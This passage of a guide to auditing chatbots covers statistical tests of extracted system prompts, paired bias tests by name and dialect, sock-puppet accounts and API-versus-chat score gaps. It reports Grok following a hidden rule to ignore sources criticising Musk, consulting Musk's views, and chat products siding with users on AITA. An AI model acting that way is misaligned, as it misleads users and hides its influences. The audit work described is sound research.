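The tester asks the product a few questions, several times each, and then asks the same model those questions the same number of times with the suspected prompt in place. Software turns every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averages the lists for each set of answers. The test statistic is the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction.

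Random sampling keeps the similarity below 1 even when the prompts are identical. To test whether chance could explain the observed similarity, the software repeatedly pools the answers to each question, randomly splits them into two new groups and recalculates the similarity. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a similarity as low as the observed one, the tester concludes that the prompts differ. Otherwise, the result is "insufficient evidence".

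Kröger and Barkett used sets of five questions. Collecting 20 answers to each question on each side of a comparison would take 200 requests, which is easy with a script but tedious by hand. They tested the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. In some comparisons they added a slant to the prompt, such as a sentence describing the model as a Christian who believes the Bible, and in the others they left the prompt unchanged.

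| | Comparisons | Correct results | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt changed | 454 | 444 | 10 missed changes |
| Prompt unchanged | 196 | 191 | 5 false positives |

These totals combine all seven experiments. In the politics experiments, the hidden text told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not mention it, and the researchers asked only general political questions. The test still missed only one of 186 changes. It also detected all 37 changes to Grok 4's long published prompt, although these all used the same altered version.

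The test can disprove an extracted prompt but not confirm it. A result of "insufficient evidence" may mean that the texts match, or that the tester asked too few questions or the wrong ones. For example, a hidden rule about laptops would probably not affect answers about religion.

The test is also very strict. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can shift the answers detectably. With enough requests, an extraction that is 90% accurate would probably fail, just as a complete invention would. Also comparing the product with the bare model, which Kröger and Barkett didn't try, might help to tell these apart. If the suspected text brings the bare model's answers much closer to the product's than an empty prompt does, it is probably at least partly right.

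The greatest practical obstacle is getting access to the same model. The tester has to run it with their own prompt, usually through the API, but some models are available only inside a product. Even when the API offers a model of the same name, it may lack the chat product's memory, search or routing. If the test then finds a difference between the two systems, it doesn't show that the prompt caused it.

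### Grok in 2025

Four incidents at xAI in 2025 show what users can learn from these methods in practice.

In February, users of the social network X asked Grok 3 who spread the most disinformation there and what instructions it was following. The model produced an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In one conversation described by Euronews (2025), it still named Musk as "a notable contender". The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction was real, saying that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that the company had withdrawn it once users pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). Euronews then tested Grok itself, and the model readily named Musk.

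This is about the best result an ordinary user can get from extraction. The text was specific and matched the model's answers, the company confirmed it, and the behaviour changed when the company removed it. But xAI wasn't yet publishing its prompts, so without Babuschkin's statement users would have had only a plausible text that the model could have made up.

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised to publish its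 system prompts on GitHub from then on. Kröger and Barkett note that it never released the altered text. Grok produced a version of the instruction when people asked, but without the original, outsiders cannot check whether that version is accurate.

By July the prompts were public, and publishing them soon seemed useful. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on 8 July that users were linking a shift in Grok's politics to new instructions, which included treating media viewpoints as biased and not avoiding politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison's best guess was that those published instructions had caused this behavior.

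xAI instead blamed other instructions, including one that read "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text didn't appear anywhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published. The public record was real but incomplete, and it had led a careful reader to the wrong lines. Because xAI was still publishing its prompts by hand, he urged it to have its software publish each new one automatically.

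The published prompts were more useful a few days later, after users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a controversial subject. xAI acknowledged this and said the model had reasoned that, because it was Grok and xAI had built it, it should look up what the company or Musk thought. xAI then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis, and anyone could see the change on GitHub. By the company's account, the earlier prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk.

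### What a genuine prompt leaves out

The goblins in Codex are a well-documented case of a habit that came from training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces them to a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. Its system prompt asked for playful language, and the passages OpenAI quotes contain nothing about goblins. But the scoring system used to train that personality favoured metaphors with creatures, and the habit spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. An ordinary user who extracted a perfect copy of their prompt would have found nothing in it to explain the habit.

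The later ban in Codex could mislead in a different way. OpenAI included the line only to suppress a habit it had found too late to train out of GPT-5.5, but a reader might think the company objected to raccoons. Training also affects how a model responds to its instructions. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small change to the prompt wouldn't have made other companies' models behave as Grok did in July 2025.

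Prompts normally contain no sign of routing or safety classifiers. A user whose question triggers a switch to a weaker model may extract that model's prompt accurately and still find no rule about switching. Extracted text may also include additions specific to the user who extracted it, so a prompt shared online may differ from the one another user gets.

Users also can't fill these gaps by asking the model why it behaves as it does, because it can give a false explanation and developers can train it to deny a habit. A genuine prompt with no instruction to favour a product is good evidence that the prompt isn't making the assistant favour it, but the assistant may still do so for other reasons.

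## Testing whether the model treats you differently

A user who suspects that a chatbot gives worse answers to people like them can run a paired test, for example by sending the same request once with their own name and once with another. This works for anything the user can change in the message, such as a name, a dialect or a stated age, but not for information the provider has attached to their account.

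### Running a paired test

Suppose Fatima Hassan asks a chatbot which painkillers she can take with her blood pressure tablets, and suspects that it refuses such questions more often because of her name. Before she sends anything, she has to decide what counts as a refusal, such as any answer that doesn't name a painkiller she could take. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing the measures in advance, because a tester who compares length, tone, warnings and refusals afterwards, and reports whichever ones differ, will produce false positives. Hassan should also fix the number of requests in advance. If she checks the totals after every few answers and stops once the gap seems convincing, her risk of a false positive rises well above 5%.

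She then writes the request, copies it and changes only the name at the bottom, for example to Emily Clark. One pair of names isn't enough for a claim about names in general, because a model may link a particular name with a famous person or a certain age. It's better to use five or ten names of each kind and spread the requests evenly among them.

Each request needs a new chat, with memory and custom instructions switched off so that the chatbot doesn't already know her real name.

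The order of the requests matters too. If Hassan sends all the requests with her own name on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, an update to the model on Monday night could produce a gap unrelated to the names. She can avoid this by sending the requests in pairs, one of each version, and tossing a coin to decide which goes first.

Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which version they're reading, because a scorer who expects a difference will tend to find one in borderline cases. Hassan has to shuffle the answers and remove the names, since chatbots often greet users by name. Ideally, he would then give the answers to a friend to score. When Abeliuk and colleagues had people rate chatbot answers, they showed the raters a placeholder instead of each name.

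A trial run with two identical versions is a good check on the whole procedure. If it produces a large difference, the order or the scoring is probably the cause.

### How many requests a test needs

Hassan's test produces two refusal rates, and the number of requests she needs depends on how far apart the true rates are. If the true rates are p1 and p2, and she sends n requests with each version, the gap between the observed rates has a variance of [p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)] / n across repeated runs of the test. Its square root, the standard error, measures how far chance typically moves the observed gap from the true one.

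Over many runs, the observed gaps form roughly a bell curve. If there is no true difference, only 5% of them are more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so Hassan accepts a gap only if it is larger than that. If there is a true difference, she wants to detect it 80% of the time, which is a common choice of power. In a bell curve, 80% of the results lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. The true gap therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives:

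n = 7.85 × [p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)] / (p1−p2)²

The 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding.

| True refusal rates | Requests per version | Time by hand, at a minute per request |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 17 | About half an hour |
| 10% and 20% | 197 | 6.5 hours |
| 10% and 12% | About 3,840 | 128 hours |

The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of requests needed. The figure of 17 is a little low, because a bell curve fits such small samples poorly, and 25 would be safer. One person can find a blatant difference in an evening and a doubling of refusals in a long day. A rise from 10% to 12% would mean a fifth more refusals for everyone affected, but detecting it would require a script.

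The table also shows how to interpret a test that finds no significant difference. If Hassan sends 197 requests per version and gets that result, she has fairly good evidence that her name doesn't double the refusal rate, but almost no evidence about whether it raises the rate by two percentage points.

When the outcome is a score, such as the length of an answer, each version needs 15.7 / d² requests. Cohen's d is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. In Rob Lynch's "winter break" test, d was about 0.34, so each month needed about 140 answers.

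### Testing many features at once

Hassan may also wonder whether her age, her spelling or the part of town she mentions affects the model's answers. Suppose she tests 20 features, none of which has any effect, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one feature will seem to matter is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then has a 0.25% risk, so Hassan accepts a gap only if it exceeds 3.02 standard errors. The 7.85 in the formula rises to 14.94, and the number of requests needed per version to tell 10% from 20% rises from 197 to about 374. Testing all 20 features, with two versions each, takes nearly 15,000 requests.

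Researchers often use a less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the differences they report. The tester first calculates each test's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. With 20 tests, the tester ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.25%, the second smallest with 0.5%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. The tester then finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold, and counts that result and all those ranked before it as findings.

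People testing by hand can save work by using a small first round to pick the most suspicious feature, then testing only that one with new requests. The second round needs no correction for testing several features, as long as the tester leaves out the answers from the first.

### Dialect and Amazon's shopping assistant

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes a test that a patient individual could copy. The researchers tested Rufus, the chatbot in Amazon's shopping app, with 30 example questions published by Amazon, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" A program rewrote each question in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, following grammatical rules that linguists had recorded. The researchers then made each version less formal in three steps. They removed the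 capital letters, then removed the punctuation, then added typing errors. Including the original questions in standard American English, this produced six dialects at four levels of formality, or 720 prompts. The researchers entered these by hand from a new account and cleared the chat history after each one.

The researchers counted two kinds of failure, "incorrect" answers and "unsure" ones, where Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked the information. For a question about a particular product, a correct answer had to point to relevant text on the product's page. This rule works well for a paired test because it leaves little to the scorer's judgement.

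Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to questions in standard American English, after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It was also unsure more often with Indian and Singaporean English. The reported results show no such difference for Chicano English, but this is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the program that converted the questions into dialect had few rules for Chicano English and left many of them unchanged.

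Much of the trouble seemed to come from missing verbs. Speakers of African American and Singaporean English often leave out "is" and "are", as in "This jacket machine washable?" When a question about a product included the verb, Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases (6%). When the verb was missing, it failed in 25 of 36 (69%), because it searched for other products instead of answering.

All 144 of these prompts came from six questions about six products, so they count as fewer than 144 independent observations. But the gap is so large that, by the formula, about six requests per version would usually reveal it. Anyone could check it by asking both versions on the pages of 20 different products. Repeating a prompt on the same page would add no information, because Rufus gave the same answer whenever Harvey and colleagues did so. Amazon was still testing Rufus at the time, so the result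 may have changed.

The researchers also built an imitation of Rufus to see whether a script could replace typing prompts by hand. They gave GPT-4o mini a system prompt that someone claimed to have extracted from the real product, then sent it 1,620 prompts. The imitation had no access to product pages, so they could only check whether it was unsure. It matched the real Rufus on this more than 90% of the time and also did worse with the minority dialects. The match rate is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds, because two chatbots that are rarely unsure will agree on most questions anyway.

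### Social class in Chilean names

Abeliuk and colleagues use the term "situated interaction auditing" for tests that keep a request the same and vary what the message reveals about the user. In their case study, they varied the user's name. They wrote 27 how-to questions in Spanish, three in each of nine areas such as health, law and employment, and began each with "My name is" followed by one of 118 full names. About half the names had surnames that earlier research had linked to high social status in Chile, and the rest had surnames linked to low status. They sent the questions through an API to GPT-4o mini and two Chinese models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-3.6-27B. The answers from GPT-4o mini and Qwen-2.5-7B cost less than $3 in total.

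Overall, the names made little difference. The clearest effects were in questions about employment, such as how to get promoted. GPT-4o mini took a more positive tone with people who had high-status names (d = 0.48), and an AI judge rated its advice to them as more helpful (d = 0.26). It used more hedging words, like "perhaps", and more emphatic words, like "definitely", with people who had low-status names. Qwen-2.5 took a more positive tone with people who had low-status names (d = 0.37). Qwen-3.6, the newest of the three, showed no significant difference in tone or in either kind of word.

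Abeliuk and colleagues used 12 measures in nine areas, so they made up to 108 comparisons for each model on social status alone. About five of those would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. They didn't correct for this across areas, models and measures, and they describe the pattern as descriptive evidence. The difference in tone would probably still be significant after a Bonferroni correction, but the difference in helpfulness wouldn't. Helpfulness was also a poor outcome to measure, because when people rated a sample of the answers, the average correlation between two raters' scores was only 0.15.

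The first names cause another problem. Every woman in the low-status group was called Nayareth and every man Byron, while those in the high-status group were all called Agustina or Agustín. Only the surnames varied. If GPT-4o mini simply writes more cheerfully to people called Agustín, the difference would look like an effect of class.

### OpenAI's study of user names

Providers can run such tests on a much larger scale. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) studied how the user's name affected answers across millions of real requests. To protect privacy, OpenAI had GPT-4o read the conversations and judge whether differences between the answers reflected a harmful stereotype. GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender, and less often on race and ethnicity.

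OpenAI found no difference in the overall quality of the answers. It found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas with older models. Stereotypes were more common in long, open-ended tasks, especially requests to write a story. The company said that it needed so much data to measure rare differences, and that individual users were unlikely to notice them. The formula supports this, since telling a rate of 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 requests per version.

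OpenAI produced these figures about its own product, used its own model as the judge, and tested models that are now old. The figures also count only differences that reflected a harmful stereotype, which according to OpenAI were less than 1% of the differences that names caused. The others included differences in tone, detail or complexity of language. A user who cares about the level of detail in their answers might find a difference with far fewer requests, though the study gives no rate for this.

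### What else changes with a name or a dialect

A paired test shows that the changed feature made the difference, but a name or dialect conveys several things at once. The problem is worst with dialect, because the tester has to rewrite the request. Earlier researchers had compared tweets in African American English with paid workers' "translations" into standard English. Harvey and colleagues found that the workers had been told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons. The workers also cut swear words they were supposed to keep, and in over 10% of the pairs the original contained more swearing than the translation. A model that reacts badly to swearing would therefore look biased against the dialect.

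Harvey and colleagues tried to avoid this by having a program change mainly the grammar, but it also changed the meaning of some Appalachian sentences, which had to be replaced. Because a program wrote the sentences, the researchers say the test provides evidence of bias against text in African American or Singaporean English, but doesn't show bias against Black Americans or Singaporeans.

Abeliuk and colleagues defend using names that signal both class and ethnicity. They argue that real names also signal both, so a test that separated the two would be tidier but less realistic. They accept that the result therefore describes a response to the combination. They are less settled on whether requests should be worded identically. Identical wording isolates the effect of the name, but people from different backgrounds phrase their requests differently. They ask researchers to state whether they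 chose to isolate that effect or to use more realistic wording.

Two very large studies have measured how much the choice of signal matters. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2. The prompts asked for health, salary or legal advice, with questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender. The researchers signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, past conversations or a direct statement, and gender in the same ways except dialect.

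In eight of the nine combinations of three topics and three models, at least two signals of race led to opposite conclusions about which group the model favoured, and the same was true of gender. A tester using only one signal would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of signals 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender, although the majority isn't necessarily right. Names and past conversations produced average gaps close to zero, so some of these contradictions are between very small effects.

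The signals also differed in how often the model recognised them. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users in 99.3% of cases when they stated their race directly, 9% to 36% when the signal was a name, depending on the list of names, and about 10% when it was dialect. Another model, OLMo-2, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect affected its answers more than those of the other two models, probably because it was reacting to the wording itself.

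*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) collected 10.5 million answers from seven models and tested for differences by age, gender and ethnicity in each of eight tasks, for a total of 24 comparisons. When the user stated the characteristic in the message, 20 of the 24 comparisons showed a significant difference. The number fell to 9 when the cue came from real people's past conversations, and to 1 when it was a name in the system prompt.

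Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may take a direct statement about the user as a request to tailor the answer. They point out that extreme tiredness with nausea can be a sign of a heart attack in women, so different advice to a man and a woman may be correct. Someone who writes "I'm a 60-year-old woman" above every question therefore isn't testing how the chatbot treats 60-year-old women who don't mention their age and sex.

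For most users, the best signal of identity to test is the one they actually send. A shopper who asks Amazon's Rufus chatbot "This jacket machine washable?" gets a bad answer whether or not the model infers their race, and can complain about that answer without showing that race caused it. A claim that the chatbot treats Black users worse needs more support. The tester should use a question whose right answer is the same for everyone, and repeat the test with a name, a dialect and a direct statement of race. If some of these signals lead to better answers and others to worse ones, the test supports only claims about particular wordings.

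### When the difference belongs to the account

None of these tests covers information the provider keeps about an account, such as an estimate of the user's age. Suppose Hassan and her neighbour each send the same medical question 1,000 times, with no names in it, and the model refuses her 30% of the time and him 10% of the time. Luck can't explain that gap. But the accounts may differ in history, age, plan or whether they have received the latest update, and the test doesn't show which of these matters. Another 10,000 requests would measure the two rates more precisely but wouldn't identify the cause, because each account counts as only one observation in a comparison between kinds of account.

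To learn whether a history of medical questions leads to more refusals, Hassan would need several accounts with such a history and several without. Suppose she finds three of each, and the three with the history have the three highest refusal rates. If history made no difference, and the accounts were otherwise comparable, any three of the six would be equally likely to have the highest rates. There are 20 ways to choose three accounts from six, so the probability of this result would be 1 in 20.

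This calculation is a permutation test, and no result from six accounts could be stronger evidence for her theory. With k accounts in each group, the smallest possible p-value is 1/C(2k,k), where C(2k,k) is the number of ways to choose k accounts from 2k.

| Accounts in each group | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 (50%) |
| 2 | 1/6 (17%) |
| 3 | 1/20 (5%) |
| 4 | 1/70 (1.4%) |

Two friends who compare their accounts therefore can't get a p-value below 50%, however many requests they send. These p-values are one-sided, so Hassan has to predict in advance which group will get more refusals. If she would count a gap in either direction, the p-values double and she needs four accounts in each group. If she tests 20 characteristics with a Bonferroni correction, she needs at least six in each group, even with one-sided tests.

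The permutation test also assumes that the groups differ only in the characteristic the tester is interested in. Real users with long medical histories on ChatGPT are probably older than those without, and may use it differently. Testers can avoid this problem by creating fake accounts, called sock puppets, and randomly assigning each one a history.

Hassan can learn a little more from her own account. She can run a paired test of how the chatbot's memory affects its answers by alternating at random between ordinary chats and temporary chats without personalisation. But other information the provider holds about her may still affect both kinds of chat, and a new account would have no history at all. She can't find out how the chatbot would answer her today if she had spent the past year asking it about something else.

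## Creating test accounts with different profiles

A tester can come closest to that comparison by opening new accounts and giving them different histories. Hassan could open eight accounts, the minimum if she would count a difference in either direction. She would pick four at random and spend a few weeks asking medical questions from those and gardening questions from the rest. Then she would ask the same question about painkillers from all eight and compare refusals between the two groups.

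### Building the accounts

Researchers have mostly used sock puppets on social media. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier audits. In one, researchers gave YouTube accounts politically slanted watch histories and tracked what the site recommended next. In others, they gave Twitter accounts a political leaning by choosing which people the accounts followed.

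A test account on a chatbot needs a history of conversations. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025), which examined what chatbots do with dead users' data, gave six accounts on ChatGPT and the companion app Replika a fake name, age, country, hobbies and credit card number, then waited a day before asking its test questions. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) took histories from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. It used 100 histories picked at random and, for each test question, the 100 closest to it in meaning. The closest histories are the better test of whether history affects answers at all, since a month of gardening questions may have no effect on an answer about painkillers.

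As in a paired test, all the accounts should get each question at about the same time. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used software that prepared a question in every window and then submitted them all within seconds. Someone working by hand can instead go through the accounts in a new random order for each question.

Some accounts should also have identical profiles, so the tester can see how much results vary when there is no known difference between accounts. For each product, Wang and colleagues gave three new accounts on the same plan the same 200 questions three times, using questions from BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes. The three Claude accounts scored within about a percentage point of each other, as did the three Gemini accounts, but the ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 93.8% and 90.7%.

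The ChatGPT difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), but it may still be real. The significance test treated every answer as independent, but all three accounts got the same questions and ChatGPT usually gave the same answer when asked again, so chance differences should be smaller than the test assumes. A tester who finds a three-point gap between two ChatGPT profiles can't attribute it to the profiles without first checking duplicates.

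In the same check, all three Claude Sonnet accounts scored about 84%, though Sonnet's chat product had scored 93% on these questions in the main experiment. This difference is unexplained, and it's a good reason to compare only accounts tested in the same batch.

### AI agents as test users

Maintaining dozens of accounts for weeks is tedious, so Morosini and colleagues used AI agents. They created 14 personas for the social network X. For each one, software randomly drew an age, gender, race, US city and level of education, in proportions that roughly matched census data and, for age, use of the platform. It then added one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center, such as "Populist Right" or "Outsider Left". They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a prompt describing the persona, and for each post it chose whether to like it, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it.

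The agents browsed X from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election. They split their time between the "For You" feed, where X's algorithm selects the posts, and the "Following" feed, which shows posts in chronological order.

The design separates a user's behavior from the profile information the platform receives. If a tester creates an account for an older woman and makes it behave as they imagine an older woman would, they can't tell whether the platform is responding to her age or to her clicks. Morosini and colleagues planned 80 accounts per persona, all with the same prompt. A quarter of them kept the original profile. The others gave X a different age, gender or location, through the date of birth, display name or internet address, while the agent behind each account kept acting as the original persona.

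The "For You" feed had a 39% higher share of toxic posts and a 23% higher share of right-leaning posts than the "Following" feed. The share of left-leaning posts didn't differ significantly. The increase in toxic posts was 80% for left-leaning personas, with no significant change for right-leaning ones.

Changing the profile had little effect on average. Of 18 comparisons, two were significant at the 5% level, and neither survived a correction for multiple tests. When the researchers analyzed each persona separately, 26 of 252 comparisons were significant, against about 13 expected by chance. Each persona's three altered groups share one baseline group, so one unusual baseline group can produce several significant results. But joint tests, which can allow for this, also found differences on all six measures. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responds to the same signal in opposite directions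 for different kinds of user, so an average can hide unequal treatment. They call this analysis exploratory, and about 15 accounts per group are too few to identify reliably which personas are affected.

The researchers planned to run 1,120 accounts, the number given in the abstract, but many failed X's verification during registration. They ran 826, typically for 12 days. Morosini and colleagues say that sock puppets cost less than recruiting people, but don't say how much theirs cost.

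They also didn't compare the agents' behaviour with that of human users. They argue that the agents don't have to imitate people faithfully, as long as every copy behaves the same way and realistically enough to trigger personalisation. This defends the comparisons between profiles well, because GPT-4o's oddities affect both sides. It defends the comparison between feeds less well, as they acknowledge. The agents opened the replies to 57% of the posts and followed an author only 13 times in 243,259 decisions. Few people use social media like that, so a feed adapted to such a user may not resemble any real person's.

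The method would probably be harder to use on a chatbot. An agent on X only chooses among four reactions, but an agent on ChatGPT would have to write messages. Its own habits would then become part of the history being tested.

### Does an API test apply to the chat product?

Researchers often test models through the API because it is faster than using the chat product. Wang and colleagues measured how well API results carry over to chat products. From March to May 2026, they sent the same questions through both to seven systems: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. They turned off memory and tools in the chat products. Gemini's web search could not be turned off, so they asked it not to search.

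The questions came from nine benchmarks, which are standard question sets with fixed scoring. The table shows the average scores of the seven systems.

| Benchmark | What it tests | API | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible ending | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% |
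| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a sentence refers to | 93.8% | 88.5% |
| BBQ | Avoiding stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert knowledge | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| AITA | Not siding with whoever asks | 79.1% | 67.2% |

All seven systems did worse in the chat product, by an average of 3.4 percentage points in the researchers' main estimate. They were also slightly less consistent there when asked the same question again.

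The largest gap, and the one most relevant to users, is on AITA. This test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and pairs each post with a version that reverses who was in the wrong. A model fails if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 73% of the pairs through the API but only 44% in the chat product, so an API test would have badly underestimated how often it flatters chat users.

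GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% on WinoGrande through the API but 75% in the chat product. That gap varied a lot among the five runs, so something may have gone wrong in only some of them. In a few cases the chat product did better. For example, GPT-5.3 Instant avoided stereotypes more often there than through the API. A tester therefore can't estimate how a model will do in the chat product by subtracting a few points from its API result.

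Wang and colleagues tried to make the API behave like the chat product by adding system prompts that other people had published for five of the systems. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the chat product's, but barely changed the average gap in accuracy. In one case the gap became much wider, with GPT-5.3 Instant's API score on HellaSwag dropping from 88% to 63%, while the chat product scored 91%. Changing the temperature and similar sampling settings made no significant difference on the two benchmarks where they tried it. The remaining explanations include hidden routing and a different version of the model under the same name, and outsiders can't tell which is correct.

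This is a problem for anyone who wants to test a homemade copy of a chatbot. Harvey and colleagues consider a copy reasonable when testing the real product is too expensive, but warn that it probably won't be faithful unless the tester knows the system prompt. The HellaSwag result suggests that a prompt found online may not be enough.

Test accounts have to be in the chat product, since the API leaves out the memories and account data being tested. The API is still useful for trying hundreds of questions quickly to find the few worth asking by hand. But a tester can't rely on it to compare two groups of users. A constant difference between API and chat results would cancel out in the comparison, but the difference varied too much from one benchmark to another to assume that.

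### How test accounts go wrong

**The history is too thin.** If the chatbot has learned too little about the invented users, both groups get the same answers and the test seems to show equal treatment. After the main questions, the tester can use each account to ask the chatbot what it knows about the user. If it can't recall any medical questions from the accounts with a medical history, the tester probably can't learn much from the test about the effect of memory. Repeating the test as the history grows also helps. On their first day on X, Morosini and colleagues' agents saw 22% fewer left-leaning posts in the "For You" feed than in the "Following" feed. Over the first week the gap was 6% and no longer significant, so a one-day audit would have found a bias that mostly faded.

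**The accounts share a device or an address.** A provider may link accounts that log in from the same laptop. The accounts could then get similar answers despite their different profiles, which would shrink any difference between the groups. But if Hassan runs all the medical accounts on her laptop and all the gardening accounts on a friend's phone, a difference between the devices will look like an effect of the history. She should split each group evenly between the devices and check whether the answers vary more by device than by profile.

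Researchers handle test accounts' internet addresses in two ways. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes renting home internet addresses in the United States and matching each account's language and time zone to its address. TikTok banned one account after the first day, when its address appeared to be outside the country. Wang and colleagues instead sent all their traffic from a single network so that location couldn't vary. Their approach is easier for an ordinary user, but it can't hide that the accounts are connected.

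**The provider recognises the automation.** The obvious signs are bans, verification requests and missing answers. Losing accounts matters most when some groups lose more than others. In the X study, about 22% of the planned accounts with an unaltered profile never ran, against 32% of those with a changed location. Morosini and colleagues argue that this only reduces the test's statistical power, because the accounts within each group were interchangeable. That is mostly right, although the accounts that ran may have had less suspicious internet addresses.

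A provider could keep answering suspected bots but give them a weaker model, which would be harder to notice. Scores in the chat product would then fall below those from the API, as Wang and colleagues found. No evidence shows that this happened, and they limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours partly to avoid detection, but their experiment can't rule it out. The best check is for a person to type a sample of the same questions into an ordinary account. Small details of automation can also matter. One chat product turned long pasted questions into file attachments, so the researchers' software had to type them in.

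**Earlier trials affect later ones.** The signs are answers that drift during the test or refer to earlier questions. This happens even when people have clear instructions. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, participants had to ask each question in a new session, but 4 of the 32 usable conversations that the researchers checked contained earlier messages. Wang and colleagues say in one part of their paper that every question had a new chat, but in another that the BBQ questions ran one after another with the earlier ones still in view. They repeated those questions in new chats for two systems and got almost the same scores, so the earlier questions probably don't explain their BBQ results.

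When memory is on, test questions asked from a sock puppet account become part of its history and can affect later answers, even in a new chat. Switching memory off prevents this, but it also stops the invented history from affecting answers through memory. Hassan will get cleaner results by asking a few questions from each of many accounts than by asking hundreds from a few accounts.

### What the terms and the law allow

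Automated testing of a chat product often breaks the provider's rules. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* prohibit "automatically or programmatically extracting data or Output", and its *Business Terms* allow customers to extract data only in the ways the API permits. A script that collects answers from ChatGPT's website therefore probably breaks the terms, while one that sends the same questions through the API is allowed. The European terms also forbid attempts to discover the "underlying components" of OpenAI's systems, except where the law overrides this. OpenAI could argue that this ban covers extracting a system prompt.

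Breaking a website's terms is generally not a crime in the United States. The main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer "without authorization". Christian Sandvig, the lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, and other researchers challenged the law in 2016. Two of them, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, wanted to test hiring sites such as LinkedIn for discrimination by creating fake job seekers and fake vacancies, which the sites' terms forbade. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in March 2020 that their plans weren't criminal under the Act. The judge reasoned that terms of service are long, change often and give people poor notice of what they forbid, and that enforcing them through criminal law would turn "each website into its own criminal jurisdiction".

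This was one judge's opinion, so the researchers appealed. The ACLU of DC, the civil liberties group that represented them, reports in its summary *Sandvig v. Barr* that they dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021.

Morosini and colleagues cite the case as a 2018 decision that allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms. The ruling that settled the question came two years later and is narrower. The court said a breach may still have consequences under civil law, so a company could sue. It also left open whether someone who continues after receiving a cease-and-desist letter from the company breaks the Act. A tester who has received such a letter is in a much weaker position than one who has only ignored the terms.

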